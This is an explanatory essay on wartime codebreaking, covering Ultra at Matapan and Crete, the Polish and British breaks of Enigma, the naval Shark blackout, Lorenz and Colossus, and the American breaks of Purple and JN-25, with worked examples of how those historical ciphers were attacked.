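# Secret codebreaking as a decisive intelligence advantage, from Ultra to AI

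## What makes a secret codebreaking success a decisive advantage?

Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, is the recovery of protected messages, or of the keys that protect them, by someone who was not given the key. States have practised it for centuries because armies, navies and embassies have to send orders and reports over channels that rivals can tap. A secret break is a working method of reading a cipher whose users do not know it has been broken. They keep revealing their plans to the enemy until they find out and change the cipher, and the method then loses most of its value. The best-documented case is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers in the Second World War, especially those of the German Enigma machine. Whether AI could give one state a similar advantage depends on conditions that are easiest to see in the wartime record.

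In March 1941 the Italian navy planned to attack British convoys carrying troops to Greece. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, nineteen-year-old Mavis Lever (later Mavis Batey) deciphered a short Italian signal that read "Today's the day minus three." According to *Obituary* (Childs, 2013), she and her colleagues worked for three days and nights until she decoded a very long message giving the Italian fleet's strength, plan of attack, locations and times. The warning went to Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded Britain's Mediterranean Fleet.

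Cunningham had to decide how to use the intelligence. In his official despatch, *Battle of Matapan* (1947), he explained that he could have moved the battle fleet west of Crete to shield the convoys, but the enemy would almost certainly have sighted it and waited until it went home to refuel. He cleared the area of convoys instead. One was already under way with troops, and he kept it on course until nightfall before turning it back, lest the enemy "smell a rat". The fleet left Alexandria at dusk on 27 March. Over the next two days it sank three heavy cruisers and two destroyers, and lost one aircraft.

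Cunningham's despatch doesn't mention decrypts, only "various indications", chiefly a rise in enemy air reconnaissance. In the covering letter he had already decided to put to sea when an aircraft sighted Italian cruisers, but in the attached narrative he decided after the sighting. Only the second version would have protected the source. The historian Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran, no longer needed to protect it by the time of his lecture. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) attributed the victory to a few German and Italian decrypts that arrived in time. How much those decrypts contained is less certain. Cunningham wrote that he knew of a threat but could not foretell its nature, which is hard to reconcile with Batey's memory of a message that spelled everything out. Either he was guarding the source or the story has been embellished over time. *Dilly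 and his Girls* (2026), a podcast episode from the Bletchley Park museum, credits the victory to codebreaking only "in part".

### Codes, ciphers and keys

Interception is the capture of a message on its way. In 1941 that mostly meant radio operators writing down Morse signals that anyone in range could hear. Senders had two basic ways of making these messages unreadable. A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups from a code book, so that 4821 might stand for "convoy". A cipher scrambles single letters, digits or bits by a rule, regardless of meaning. The key is the secret setting or number that determines how the rule applies; on a machine such as Enigma, it was the day's arrangement of the moving parts. A good system stays safe even if the enemy has an identical machine, as long as the key stays secret.

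Many services combined the two methods. They turned the message into code groups and then disguised the groups with an additive, a string of digits that the sender adds without carrying. Adding 7365 to the code group 4821 this way gives 1186. The receiver, who has the same list of additives, subtracts 7365 to get 4821 back.

If the additive is random, as long as the message, and never used again, it is a one-time pad, and no amount of work will break it, because every possible message of that length fits the intercept equally well. Reusing the additive removes this guarantee. Suppose a careless clerk uses 7365 a second time, on the code group 2057, and sends 9312. An eavesdropper who subtracts this intercept from the first, again without carrying, gets 2874. This is also the difference between the code groups 4821 and 2057, because the additive cancels out. The eavesdropper can then try to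 work out the two code groups without knowing the additive.

Codebreakers usually start from a crib, a stretch of plain text that they guess is in the message. Crypto Museum recounts an extreme case, Batey's break into the Italian Enigma machine. She noticed that one intercepted message contained no Ls. Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, so she guessed that an operator sending a test message had kept pressing the L key. That made the entire message a crib, and from it she could work out the machine's wiring.

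### Encryption today

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one key, as two Enigma operators did, and they have to get that key to each other without anyone stealing it on the way. Public-key encryption avoids this problem. Each user publishes one key and keeps a second one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The two keys are mathematically related, so the scheme is safe only if deriving the private key from the published one requires solving a very hard problem, such as finding the factors of an enormous number. Public-key methods are slow, so software mostly uses them to agree on a fresh symmetric key and then encrypts the traffic with that key. An attacker who breaks the public-key step can therefore get the symmetric key and read the traffic.

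Digital signatures reverse the key roles used in encryption, so the sender signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Someone who breaks a signature scheme can forge a payment order or software update that passes as genuine, but this doesn't let them read encrypted messages. Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

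Cryptographers state the strength of all these systems as a security level in bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this measure in its glossary entry *security strength*: a system has a strength of n bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^n operations. Breaking a 128-bit system would take about 3.4 × 10^38 operations, or about 10^19 years on a computer that performs a trillion operations a second. NIST no longer regards 80 bits as sufficient.

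In practice, a cipher's security rating reflects the best publicly known attack. Suppose one state secretly finds a way to break a cipher in 2^60 steps, while everyone else still rates it at 128 bits. A computer that performs a trillion steps per second could then break it in about thirteen days. Because the cipher has not changed and the attack is secret, its users have no reason to doubt it.

### Why the victim can end the advantage

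A codebreaking advantage depends on secrecy because a state that learns its rival is reading its messages can respond quickly. It can stop transmitting that afternoon, issue new keys within days and new code books within weeks or months, and introduce a new machine in somewhat longer. These measures are a burden, but a much smaller one than losing a fleet. Knowing that a rival has an atomic bomb, by contrast, does little to protect a state, because the bomb works even on a target that expects it and the remedies (shelters, air defences, a bomb of one's own) take years.

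A target can also shut codebreakers out without learning that they had broken its codes. Hinsley recounted that Bletchley read the German army's Enigma in North Africa from mid-September 1941, lost it early that December, and recovered one of the keys only in mid-April. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in the autumn of 1942, they were using a new key, and Allied shipping losses rose steeply until Bletchley broke it in December. On D-Day, Bletchley could temporarily no longer read the link between Berlin and Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west.

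Changing keys does not protect messages already sent under the old ones. If the rival stored last year's intercepts and has a method that works on them, it can still read those messages.

How much the victim has to replace depends on how the rival got in. A thief who copies a key or code book can read what it protects, but must steal again when it changes. A machine secretly weakened by its maker keeps exposing messages after key changes, but only those of the customers who bought it, and an engineer who takes it apart or an employee who talks can reveal the weakness. A weakness found by mathematics is in the cipher itself, so it survives new keys and affects everyone who uses the cipher in the same way. Finding it leaves no missing book or bribed clerk for the victim to discover, and the only real remedy is to replace the cipher everywhere. However, other mathematicians can find the same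 weakness by their own work, which they can't do with a stolen key. Wartime breaks often depended on more than one weakness; Batey's needed both a flaw in the machine and a lazy operator.

### Five conditions for a break to matter

Being able to read a cipher gives a decisive advantage only if other conditions are met. The enemy has to send the message where the codebreaker can intercept it, and the codebreaker has to read it in time. The commander has to understand it, trust it and have forces that can act on it. The enemy must also not notice that its cipher has been broken. The military historian John Keegan gave a similar list in *Intelligence in War* (2003): acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. He leaves out secrecy, perhaps because he was explaining single battles, where it matters less whether the codebreaking will work again.

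Interception failed in France for most of the war because German forces there communicated by land-line. Until the end of 1943, Hinsley noted, the Allies had no Ultra on whether the Germans would be too strong for the planned landings. They relied instead on agents, resistance groups and aerial photographs. Decrypts began to supply some of the missing information only in early 1944, when the Germans started using new ciphers by radio and Bletchley broke some of them.

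The desert war shows how delay reduces the value of decrypts. Decrypts revealed a month ahead that General Rommel would attack the British line at Gazala, in Libya, in late May 1942, but not how he would do it. Until midway through the battle, Bletchley was reading his army's messages at least a week late. Rommel won the battle. From the first week of June the average delay fell to 24 hours, and the British stopped him short of Cairo. General Auchinleck, who commanded them, believed that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through". A week-old order is almost worthless in a tank battle, but the shorter delay may not explain the whole difference, because Bletchley also broke additional keys that summer.

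Before the German airborne invasion of Crete in May 1941, Ultra gave General Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealander in charge of the defence, the enemy's plan. The Germans still took the island, though with heavy losses, and historians continue to argue about why. Bennett, who worked at Bletchley and wrote some of the signals to Freyberg, observed that how the intelligence was used is even more disputed than the intelligence itself.

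One criticism of Freyberg is that he misunderstood a signal on 21 May, expected a landing from the sea and held back a counter-attack that might have saved the airfield at Maleme. NZHistory's *The Controversies* treats this as too simple, because the counter-attack involved only two battalions against Germans reinforced the day before, and might have failed whenever it was launched. The worst shortage was in the air. London expected the Germans to bring 885 bombers and fighters, while the RAF on Crete in late April had seven Hurricanes, one with a hole through its wing spar. On the ground, the problem was more where the troops were placed. Stubbs calculated in *Indefensible?* that Freyberg had more than 42,000 men but only 989 in the immediate defence of Maleme, which Ultra had identified as a primary target.

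Freyberg's son offered a different explanation in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to the editor of The Spectator. He wrote that his father knew where the attack would come, but that General Wavell, his superior in Cairo, forbade him to move troops on the strength of Ultra alone because London would rather lose Crete than risk the source. If so, protecting the source kept Freyberg from using the intelligence it provided. The account rests on letters held by the family and on what Freyberg told his son more than twenty years after the battle. It is also hard to reconcile with Stubbs's finding that Freyberg's own instruction of 3 May drew heavily on Ultra, and that he directed a subordinate that same day to strengthen the airfield defences. Even so, commanders did face a conflict between using Ultra and protecting it, which Cunningham avoided at Matapan because he could hide his preparations.

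A country can also lose the means to act on decrypts after it has begun to benefit from them. In late 1941 the British were using Italian decrypts to sink Rommel's supply ships. Germany responded to the losses by sending aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These neutralised the British base on Malta, so the shipping decrypts lost their value even though Bletchley was still reading the messages.

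### Decisive and useful

A codebreaking success is a decisive advantage if it settles the outcome of a war or a rivalry, rather than just helping one side. The test is to imagine the same war without the break and ask whether the other side would have won. Hinsley's answers differ from case to case. The British had a steady stream of Ultra at El Alamein in October 1942, but he thought it counted for less than their superiority of about five to one in tanks and in the air. He credited the setback to the U-boats in the second half of 1941 entirely to Ultra, which is a decisive effect on a campaign. He dismissed the claim that Ultra won the war as a whole, since Britain had survived until June 1941 with little benefit from it.

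Keegan was more sceptical still, holding that willpower in combat "always counts for more than foreknowledge". Warner, in *Intelligence in War*, a review of Keegan's book for the CIA's journal, found the thesis sound but hardly new, and could think of no working historian of intelligence who disagreed. Elder (2006) soon disagreed in the same journal, in an article also titled *Intelligence in War*, and argued from five battles that good intelligence lets an inferior force win. One was Tannenberg, in 1914, where two Russian armies together outnumbered the Germans. The Russians sent orders by radio without a cipher. The Germans learned from one intercept that the First Army needed at least three days to reach the Second, and from another how the Second was deployed. They encircled the Second and captured some 95,000 men.

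Yet Elder also wrote that intelligence "did not win the battle", and that its decisive role lay in how the Germans placed their units. Keegan could have accepted most of that. The five battles are also all victories, and a fair count would include Crete, where the defenders had excellent warning and lost. Elder's cases make it plausible that foreknowledge can decide a battle. Deciding a war is much harder, because the five conditions must hold repeatedly against an enemy who keeps losing and has good reason to wonder why.

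## How did the Allies break Enigma and keep reading it?

The Allies had to break Enigma again every day, network by network, until the end of the war, because its settings changed daily and each German network had its own. Polish mathematicians worked out the first methods in 1932. Over the next ten years the Germans made those methods and their successors useless several times, usually without knowing that the methods existed.

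### The machine

An Enigma machine looked like a portable typewriter with 26 small lamps in place of the type. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit up to show the enciphered letter. The current from the key first crossed the plugboard, a panel on the front where cables swapped letters in pairs. A cable joining A and Q, for example, turned every A into a Q and every Q into an A. The current then ran through three rotors, each of which changed the letter again. A rotor was a wheel with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wiring between the faces. After the last rotor, the current reached the reflector, whose 26 contacts were wired together in 13 pairs. The reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard again and on to a lamp.

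The right-hand rotor moved one step at every keystroke, and once per turn it also moved the rotor next to it. A movable ring on each rotor set the point at which this happened. Because of this movement, a letter typed twice in a row usually came out as two different letters. As Wilcox (2024) noted in *Solving the Enigma*, the cipher letters now all turned up about equally often, so codebreakers could no longer use the old method of counting which ones occurred most.

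The reflector made the machine easy to use. If A lit G at some setting, then G lit A at the same setting, so the receiver only had to type the cipher text into an identical machine to read it. But the reflector also meant that no letter could come out as itself, which was the flaw Batey exploited in the Italian machine. The current could not return along the wire it had gone out on, and *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a reflector that mapped a letter to itself would have caused a short circuit.

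An enemy who had captured a machine and all its rotors still had to find the day's settings. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, worked out how many there were. The German army and air force picked three rotors from a box of five and put them in order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, so there were 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard normally had ten cables. There are 230,230 ways to choose the twenty letters they connect, and 19 × 17 × 15 × … × 1 = 654,729,075 ways to pair those letters off, which makes 150,738,274,937,250 wirings, or about 1.5 × 10^14. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. (Miller's own total is about 10^23, because he also counted 676 positions of the rings.)

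In modern terms, that is a key of about 67 bits. A computer trying a trillion settings a second would need five years to go through them all, and nobody had a computer in 1940. But the plugboard accounts for almost all of those settings. Without it there are only 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560, which a machine with spinning drums can search in a day. The most successful attacks on Enigma avoided having to search through the plugboard settings.

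### The Polish break

German stations began sending machine-enciphered messages in July 1928, and the Polish Cipher Bureau at first made no progress in breaking them. It then trained mathematics students, an approach other countries' bureaus had not thought of. In September 1932 it hired three of them, including 27-year-old Marian Rejewski, who gave his own account in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*.

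Rejewski started from the way operators began their messages. If all the messages had started from the same rotor position, the first letters of the day's messages would have formed one simple substitution cipher, the second letters another, and so on. To avoid this, each operator made up three letters for each message, the message key, as its starting position. To tell the receiver the key, he set his rotors to a position from the day's key list and typed the three letters twice, in case of bad reception. He put the six resulting letters at the head of the message.

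Typing the key twice was a mistake because it linked the first and fourth letters of every message. If a message began with D and had V in fourth place, Rejewski did not know what letter the operator had typed, but he knew it was the same one both times, so D and V belonged together that day. If another message began with V and had P in fourth place, and a third began with P and had F, he could write the chain D, V, P, F. With about sixty messages, he had enough links to follow every chain until it closed into a loop. In one of his examples, the alphabet split into two loops of ten letters, two loops of two, and the single letters A and S.

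Loops of the same length always came in pairs, and Rejewski proved why. At any one position Enigma only swaps letters in 13 pairs, and combining two such sets of swaps always produces this pattern. A letter and its encipherment must also lie in different loops of equal length. In the example, if an operator had chosen AAA as his message key, the first letter he sent must have been S. Operators did choose keys such as AAA and BBB, and by testing guesses of this kind Rejewski recovered the day's message keys. These gave him the six permutations, which are the complete scramblings of the alphabet at the first six positions. He still did not know how the rotors were wired.

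Rejewski now had six equations and four unknowns: the plugboard, the connection from the plugboard to the rotors, the right-hand rotor, and everything to the left of it, which he could treat as one block because it seldom moved during six keystrokes. He could not solve for that many unknowns. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a spy who worked at the German cipher agency, was selling documents to a French intelligence officer, Gustave Bertrand, who passed them to Warsaw. Rejewski's superiors held them back until, according to Wilcox, it was obvious that he would get no further without them. The documents included the daily keys for September and October 1932, which gave him the plugboard settings.

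That left the connection from the plugboard to the rotors. On the commercial Enigma, which the Poles had bought legally, it followed the order of the keyboard, and Rejewski lost so much time assuming the same of the military model that the bureau nearly gave up. Around the end of 1932 he guessed that the Germans had wired it in alphabetical order, and the equations then gave him the wiring of the right-hand rotor. He was lucky again because the Germans changed the order of the rotors only once a quarter at that time, and September and October fall in different quarters. The right-hand slot therefore held a different rotor in each month, and he could work out both. The third rotor and the reflector were not hard after that.

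Rejewski called Bertrand's material "the decisive factor" in the break. He added that a method that doesn't require the material has since been found, at least in theory, but the method is laborious and he doubted his director would have had the patience for it.

Knowing the wiring gave the Poles a working copy of the machine, but they still had to find the settings every day. Rejewski noticed that the plugboard changed which letters were in the loops but not how long the loops were. He and his colleagues therefore built a device to catalogue the loop lengths for all 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 settings of the three rotors then in use. The card index took over a year to make, but they could then find a day's key in 10 to 15 minutes. On 2 November 1937, just as the cards were ready, the Germans introduced a new reflector and the Poles had to start again. Even so, when they kept count for two weeks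 early in 1938, they were reading about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted.

In September 1938 the Germans stopped using a common starting position, which made the new index useless for military traffic. Within a couple of weeks the Poles thought of two replacements. One was the *bomba*, six linked sets of Enigma rotors that ran through all 17,576 positions in about two hours. The other was a system of perforated sheets devised by Henryk Zygalski, which let light through when stacked only at possible settings. Then, in December, the Germans added two rotors to the original three. The Nazi party's security service adopted the new rotors but kept the old procedure for message keys, which let Rejewski work out the new wiring from its traffic. But the Poles lacked the capacity to deal with sixty rotor orders instead of six, and had finished only two of the sixty sets of sheets.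 They could read military messages only when the three old rotors happened to be in the machine, about one day in ten.

On 25 and 26 July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, Polish codebreakers told the British and French everything they knew about Enigma. Until then they had kept their success secret even from the French. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox first asked how the plugboard was connected to the rotors. He was furious to learn that the wiring followed alphabetical order, because nobody on the British side had tried that.

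### The bombe

The Polish methods all relied on the doubled message key, and the Germans could stop doubling it at any time. By the autumn of 1940 Rejewski, who was then working in France, found that another change had made the sheets useless. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley Park at the outbreak of war, designed a machine that worked from cribs instead. It would work however the Germans sent their keys, as long as they sent predictable messages.

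The first step was to find where in the message the crib belonged. Wilcox works through an invented example, in English for convenience. Two aircraft have attacked a U-boat commanded by a man named Markworth, and the codebreaker guesses that his report contains the words MARKWORTH ATTACKED BY TWO PURSUIT PLANES, with an X for each space, as was German practice. The intercept begins VWHCDIUGH. Written underneath, the name lines up like this:

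```
Intercept   V  W  H  C  D  I  U  G  H
Crib        M  A  R  K  W  O  R  T  H
```

The last letter is H in both rows. Enigma could not encipher H as H, so the crib does not start here. The intercept has 50 letters and the crib 41, which leaves ten possible starting places. Nine of them line up at least one letter with itself, so the crib can only start at the sixth letter.

Long cribs made wrong placements much easier to rule out. A 41-letter crib in the wrong place produces no clash about one time in five, while the nine letters of the name alone would produce none seven times in ten.

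Next the codebreaker looked for loops, in which one pair of letters leads to another and finally back to the start. Eight pairs matter here, numbered by their place in the crib:

```
Position    2  4  6  9 10 14 16 19
Intercept   U  H  U  A  O  W  A  W
Crib        A  K  O  H  X  A  K  X
```

K and H encipher into each other at position 4, H and A at position 9, and A and K at position 16. These pairs form a closed loop, A–H–K–A. A longer loop runs through A, U, O, X and W.

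The loops let codebreakers test a rotor setting without knowing the plugboard connections. A codebreaker could pick one setting and assume that the plugboard joined A to Q. If the rotors turned Q into U at position 9, the plugboard had to join H to U. If they turned U into T at position 4, it had to join K to T. If they turned T into D at position 16, it had to join A to D. But the plugboard could join A to only one letter, so either the assumption or the rotor setting was wrong.

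*Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) credits Turing with seeing that such loops could be built as electric circuits. In his machine, the bombe, sets of drums copied the rotors at each position in the loop. A current entering on the wire for "A is joined to Q", for example, came out on the wire for "A is joined to D", then went round again to reach other wires. At a wrong setting it usually spread to all 26 wires, which meant that every possible partner for A led to a contradiction, and the drums moved on. At the right setting the true partner led back only to itself, so the current could not reach all 26 wires, and the bombe stopped. At each setting, the bombe therefore tested the 26 possible partners for one letter at once, instead of a hundred and fifty million million plugboard wirings.

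Wrong settings could also pass by accident. With one loop, roughly two in three would. With two loops through the same letter, about one in 26 would, which still left some 676 false stops for each rotor order. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, eliminated most of them with a simple addition called the diagonal board. This grid of wires also applied every deduction in reverse, because if the plugboard joins H to U, it also joins U to H. In the example, U belongs to the longer loop, so the deduction about H would immediately start a current there too and expose contradictions much sooner. Letters outside any loop now helped too, and the codebreakers could use cribs that had been too poor before. Each bombe run now gave only a few stops, which the staff tested on a copy of the Enigma.

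### Daily production

The bombes with Welchman's board came into service in the late summer of 1940. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service ran them and took 35 to 50 minutes to set one up for a new crib. A full search of the sixty rotor orders then took one bombe about 17 hours, so the speed of codebreaking depended on how many bombes Bletchley had. It had five in June 1941, sixteen that December (four of them out of order) and about seventy by June 1943. The British Tabulating Machine Company built around 210 during the war.

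Bletchley's staff grew in step, from about 150 in 1939 to 3,500 by 1942 and 10,000 at the end of the war, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare. *The History of Hut 6, Vol. 3*, the official record of the section that attacked army and air force Enigma, lists 64,000 intercepted message parts for one month in mid-1942, or about 2,100 a day. The section must have decrypted fewer, since it had not broken every key. The same record lists 160 breaks in one month and 241 in another soon after, or about five and then eight a day.

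Bletchley's knowledge of the standard rotors stayed useful for years because the Germans never rewired them during the war. But a day's settings worked only for that day's messages, so Bletchley needed another crib or another mistake to find the next day's. The Germans provided many of both. A weather station on the Bay of Biscay sent a report at seven every evening that opened with the same words. When a U-boat surfaced after a long dive, it would ask for the messages it had missed, and the shore station resent them word for word under the new day's key. Early in 1942, according to *The History of Hut 6, Vol. 2*, the section was breaking into a key it called Orange because operators at one station still favoured message keys like AAA, ten years after Rejewski had profited from the same habit. On a related network, the Germans had used one month's keys for three months in a row.

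When the Germans made no mistakes the codebreakers could use, the British sometimes provoked messages that would help them break Enigma. The Royal Air Force laid mines in places where the German navy would have to report clearing them. The navy often sent the report both in Enigma and in a simpler dockyard cipher that Bletchley could already read, so the dockyard version gave the codebreakers a crib for the Enigma one.

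### The naval key and the Shark blackout

The German navy used Enigma more carefully. Its machines took three rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 orders, and its operators took their message keys from a book, so nobody could pick AAA. A bombe could do about fifty runs a day, so it would have needed almost a week to try every order. Worse, Bletchley had hardly any cribs, because it had read too few naval messages to know what they were likely to contain.

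The British broke into naval Enigma with the help of captured material. They took two of the German navy's three extra rotors from the crew of U-33 in February 1940, and got the last one later that year. Wilcox says it came from U-13 in May. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, dates the capture to August and says nobody now knows how or where it happened. The rotors alone were not enough. In April 1940 the Royal Navy had also seized a German patrol vessel with useful papers aboard, but sailors seem to have looted it before intelligence officers could search it properly. The head of Bletchley's naval section thought afterwards that this had set the work back a year. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, considered that view speculative but reasonable.

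Planned raids on two German weather ships produced the keys for June and July 1941. Bletchley read the main naval key without delay in those months, and learned enough about the messages to carry on from August without stolen keys. Turing had also invented Banburismus, a statistical method for comparing messages to find out which rotors were in the machine. On a good day it cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between three and sixty. It needed 300 to 400 messages a day and up-to-date copies of the tables the Germans used to disguise their message keys.

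On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic and Mediterranean switched to a new key, which Bletchley called Shark, and a new machine with a fourth rotor. Bletchley could not read their messages again until 13 December, so for ten months it could not use decrypts to steer Atlantic convoys away from the waiting U-boats. Yet it had known the new rotor's wiring since December 1941, because a U-boat operator had mistakenly sent a message with the fourth rotor in use and then repeated it in three-rotor form so that the recipient could read it.

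The wiring was not the obstacle, but the fourth rotor could stand in any of 26 positions. It could not change places with the others, so there were still 336 orders, but a search of sixty orders that used to take 17 hours would now take one of the existing bombes 442 hours, or 18 days. Banburismus was no longer practical either, since it would have needed about 7,800 messages a day. Twelve days before the new machine came in, the Germans had also replaced the code book U-boats used for weather reports, which had been one of Bletchley's main sources of cribs. The codebreakers might have coped with one of these changes, but together they shut them out.

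On 30 October 1942 British ships forced U-559 to the surface off Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier swam across, went below while the boat was filling with water, and passed papers up to Tommy Brown, a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant. The submarine sank suddenly with Fasson and Grazier inside, where they had stayed to get a piece of equipment out. Erskine thought it was almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma, which Bletchley did not need.

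The papers provided a crib, which the machine could not have done. They included the new weather code book, which reached the codebreakers on 24 November. A U-boat used this book to turn its weather observations into short code groups, then enciphered them on Enigma and sent them to shore. The Germans there deciphered the report and broadcast the weather again in a different cipher, which Bletchley's meteorologists had been reading since February 1941. The meteorologists therefore knew what weather the U-boat had reported, and the codebreakers could use the book to work out the exact letters the operator had typed into his Enigma, which served as the crib.

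After hundreds of bombe runs, Bletchley found that the U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, where it had no effect, because the shore weather stations had only three-rotor machines. The old bombes could therefore find the settings of the other three rotors, and Bletchley then had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth to read the rest of the day's traffic. Erskine judged that without the papers from U-559, Bletchley could not have read Shark before four-rotor bombes arrived in June 1943, and perhaps not even then, because those bombes also needed cribs.

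The relief was short, because the Germans brought in another edition of the weather book on 10 March 1943. Bletchley warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read Shark for months, but it was reading it again in nine days, thanks to the other code book from U-559, which the U-boats used for reporting convoys. Between 10 March and the end of June it broke Shark on 90 days out of 112. Some keys that summer took as long as 26 days, far too late to save a convoy, and Bletchley solved the key for 2 June 1943 only in June 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

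More machines made the supply of decrypts steadier. The US Navy had lost patience with British promises of a four-rotor bombe, and in September 1942 it approved its own, designed by Joseph Desch of the National Cash Register Company in Ohio. The machine still needed a crib, but it could run through every position of all four rotors, for one rotor order, in twenty minutes. The navy built 121 of them for about six million dollars, and about 700 people operated them. The navy took over Shark at the end of 1943. By the spring of 1944 it had 96 bombes at work, and the average delay in finding the day's key was twelve hours. Nearly half the machines' time then went to army and air force keys for the British.

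### Lorenz and Colossus

For traffic between Berlin and its senior commanders, the German army used a different machine, the Lorenz, which enciphered teleprinter messages by adding a stream of key characters to the text. In August 1941 an operator sent two long messages with the same stream, the same mistake that makes a one-time pad breakable. Bletchley recovered about 3,700 characters of the stream and by January 1942 had worked out the structure of the machine, which the codebreakers didn't see until May 1945. Finding the wheel settings for each message took an enormous amount of counting, so Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built an electronic computer, Colossus, to do it. Colossus did its first real job in February 1944, and ten were in use by the end of the war. Rejewski believed it was the last in a line of Enigma-breaking machines that began with his own, but Jack Good, who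 had worked on both ciphers at Bletchley, wrote in an afterword to Rejewski's article that Colossus had nothing to do with Enigma or the bombe. The link to Rundstedt that Bletchley temporarily lost around D-Day used Lorenz.

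## How were Japanese codes broken, and what did that win?

By the time Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for over a year. The attack still surprised them, because Japan's diplomats and its navy used different systems. The foreign ministry enciphered its messages on a machine that the Americans called Purple. The navy used a code book and additives. The Americans called this system JN-25 and could read almost none of it until early 1942. Reading it helped them win the Battle of Midway that June.

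### Purple

William Friedman, the US Army's principal cryptanalyst, described how the Americans first heard of the new machine in *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine* (1940). Tokyo used its older ciphers, which his team could already read, to tell its embassies that the machine would come into service on 20 February 1939.

In the first messages sent on the new machine, six of the 26 letters appeared far more often than the others, as had happened with the older machine. Both machines split the alphabet into a group of six letters and a group of twenty and scrambled each group separately, so a letter from the six could only be enciphered as one of the six. If the day's six included common letters such as E and A, all six became common in the ciphertext.

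The six were the weak part of the machine. It had only 25 scrambled alphabets for them and went through these in the same order over and over again. By 10 April, seven weeks after Purple came in, the team had worked out all 25 and could fill in the six letters in almost any message of reasonable length. In one of Friedman's examples the six were A, D, E, H, Q and R:

```
Intercept  B R A X E F Q C E V Q O O X H E C F D L N H Q R V Q P P L C E R P
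The six    . H E . A . A . E . E . . . E R . . E . . R E Q . E . . . . H A .
```

The gaps are easy to fill, and the text begins THE JAPANESE GOVERNMENT REQUESTS THAT. Most messages were much harder, because they were in Japanese and full of abbreviations, such as CFC for a full stop and BKW for the United States. The most useful messages quoted documents in English. When the codebreakers recognised a quoted document, they looked for the original in American government files, and could sometimes then reconstruct 90 to 95 per cent of the message.

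This gave them long cribs for about fifteen messages, but they could find no pattern in how the machine enciphered the other twenty letters. Repeated groups of cipher letters were even rarer than in random text. To see a pattern, the team needed at least twenty messages sent on the same day from the same starting position, but among more than a thousand intercepts they had only about half a dozen such pairs. So they found a way to convert messages from different days, with different plugboard connections, to a common basis, which gave them six messages they could compare directly.

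At about 2 p.m. on 20 September 1940, one of the team found repeated sequences in tables made from those six messages. Friedman doesn't name the person in his report, but *Genevieve Grotjan's Discovery* credits Grotjan, a junior cryptanalyst who had spent many months on the project. The team read its first two Purple messages a week later, on the day Germany, Italy and Japan signed their alliance.

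The codebreakers could now deduce how the machine worked. It used thirteen 25-position stepping switches, an ordinary part of automatic telephone exchanges. One switch handled the group of six letters, and the other twelve, in three banks of four, handled the group of twenty. One bank moved at every letter, another every 25 letters and the last every 625, so the three banks returned to their starting position only after 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 letters. The team had never seen this sequence repeat because the longest message it had reconstructed was a little over 1,500 letters.

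The team used these deductions to build a hand-operated copy of a machine that none of them had seen, and ordered parts for two automatic ones. Friedman's team worked from intercepts and the papers that Japanese diplomats quoted, whereas Rejewski had needed stolen keys to get as far with Enigma. The work took eighteen months. Friedman supervised the later part of it, while Frank Rowlett and Robert Ferner directed it from day to day. Friedman wrote that no one person deserved most of the credit.

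### JN-25

The Japanese navy's system used books rather than a machine. The NSA (2021), the American codebreaking agency, describes a code book of about 27,500 entries and an additive book of 300 pages, each with 100 random five-digit numbers. Clerks disguised the code groups with numbers from the additive book, and each message included an indicator showing the receiver where in the additive book to start.

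The additive book contained 30,000 numbers, which would have been enough for a one-time pad only until the navy had used each of them once. A thousand messages of sixty groups each need 60,000 additives, so on average the clerks would use every number twice. Here is what happens when two messages share an additive, with the groups shortened to four digits:

```
               First message   Second message
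Code group          3841            7205
Additive            9467            9467
Sent                2208            6662
```

Subtracting 6662 from 2208 without borrowing gives 6646, the same as subtracting 7205 from 3841, because the additive cancels out. If both code groups are common ones the codebreaker already knows, he can find the pair in a table of differences. Subtracting 3841 from 2208 then gives him the additive, 9467, which he can strip from every other message that used the same place in the book.

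The Japanese made this easier by using only code groups divisible by three, according to ibiblio, an online archive. The rule let the receiver catch copying errors, but it also let a codebreaker test a guess at the additive. If he subtracted the right additive from a column of messages, every result was a multiple of three, whereas with a wrong one usually only about a third were. A long column therefore ruled out most wrong guesses. Christensen quotes Turing's description of an American machine that ran this test. The makers of the bombe had built a similar machine for the British in early 1940.

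After removing the additives, the codebreakers still had to work out what each code group meant. They started with routine messages that had a fixed form, such as requests to enter port, medical reports and the daily positions of convoys.

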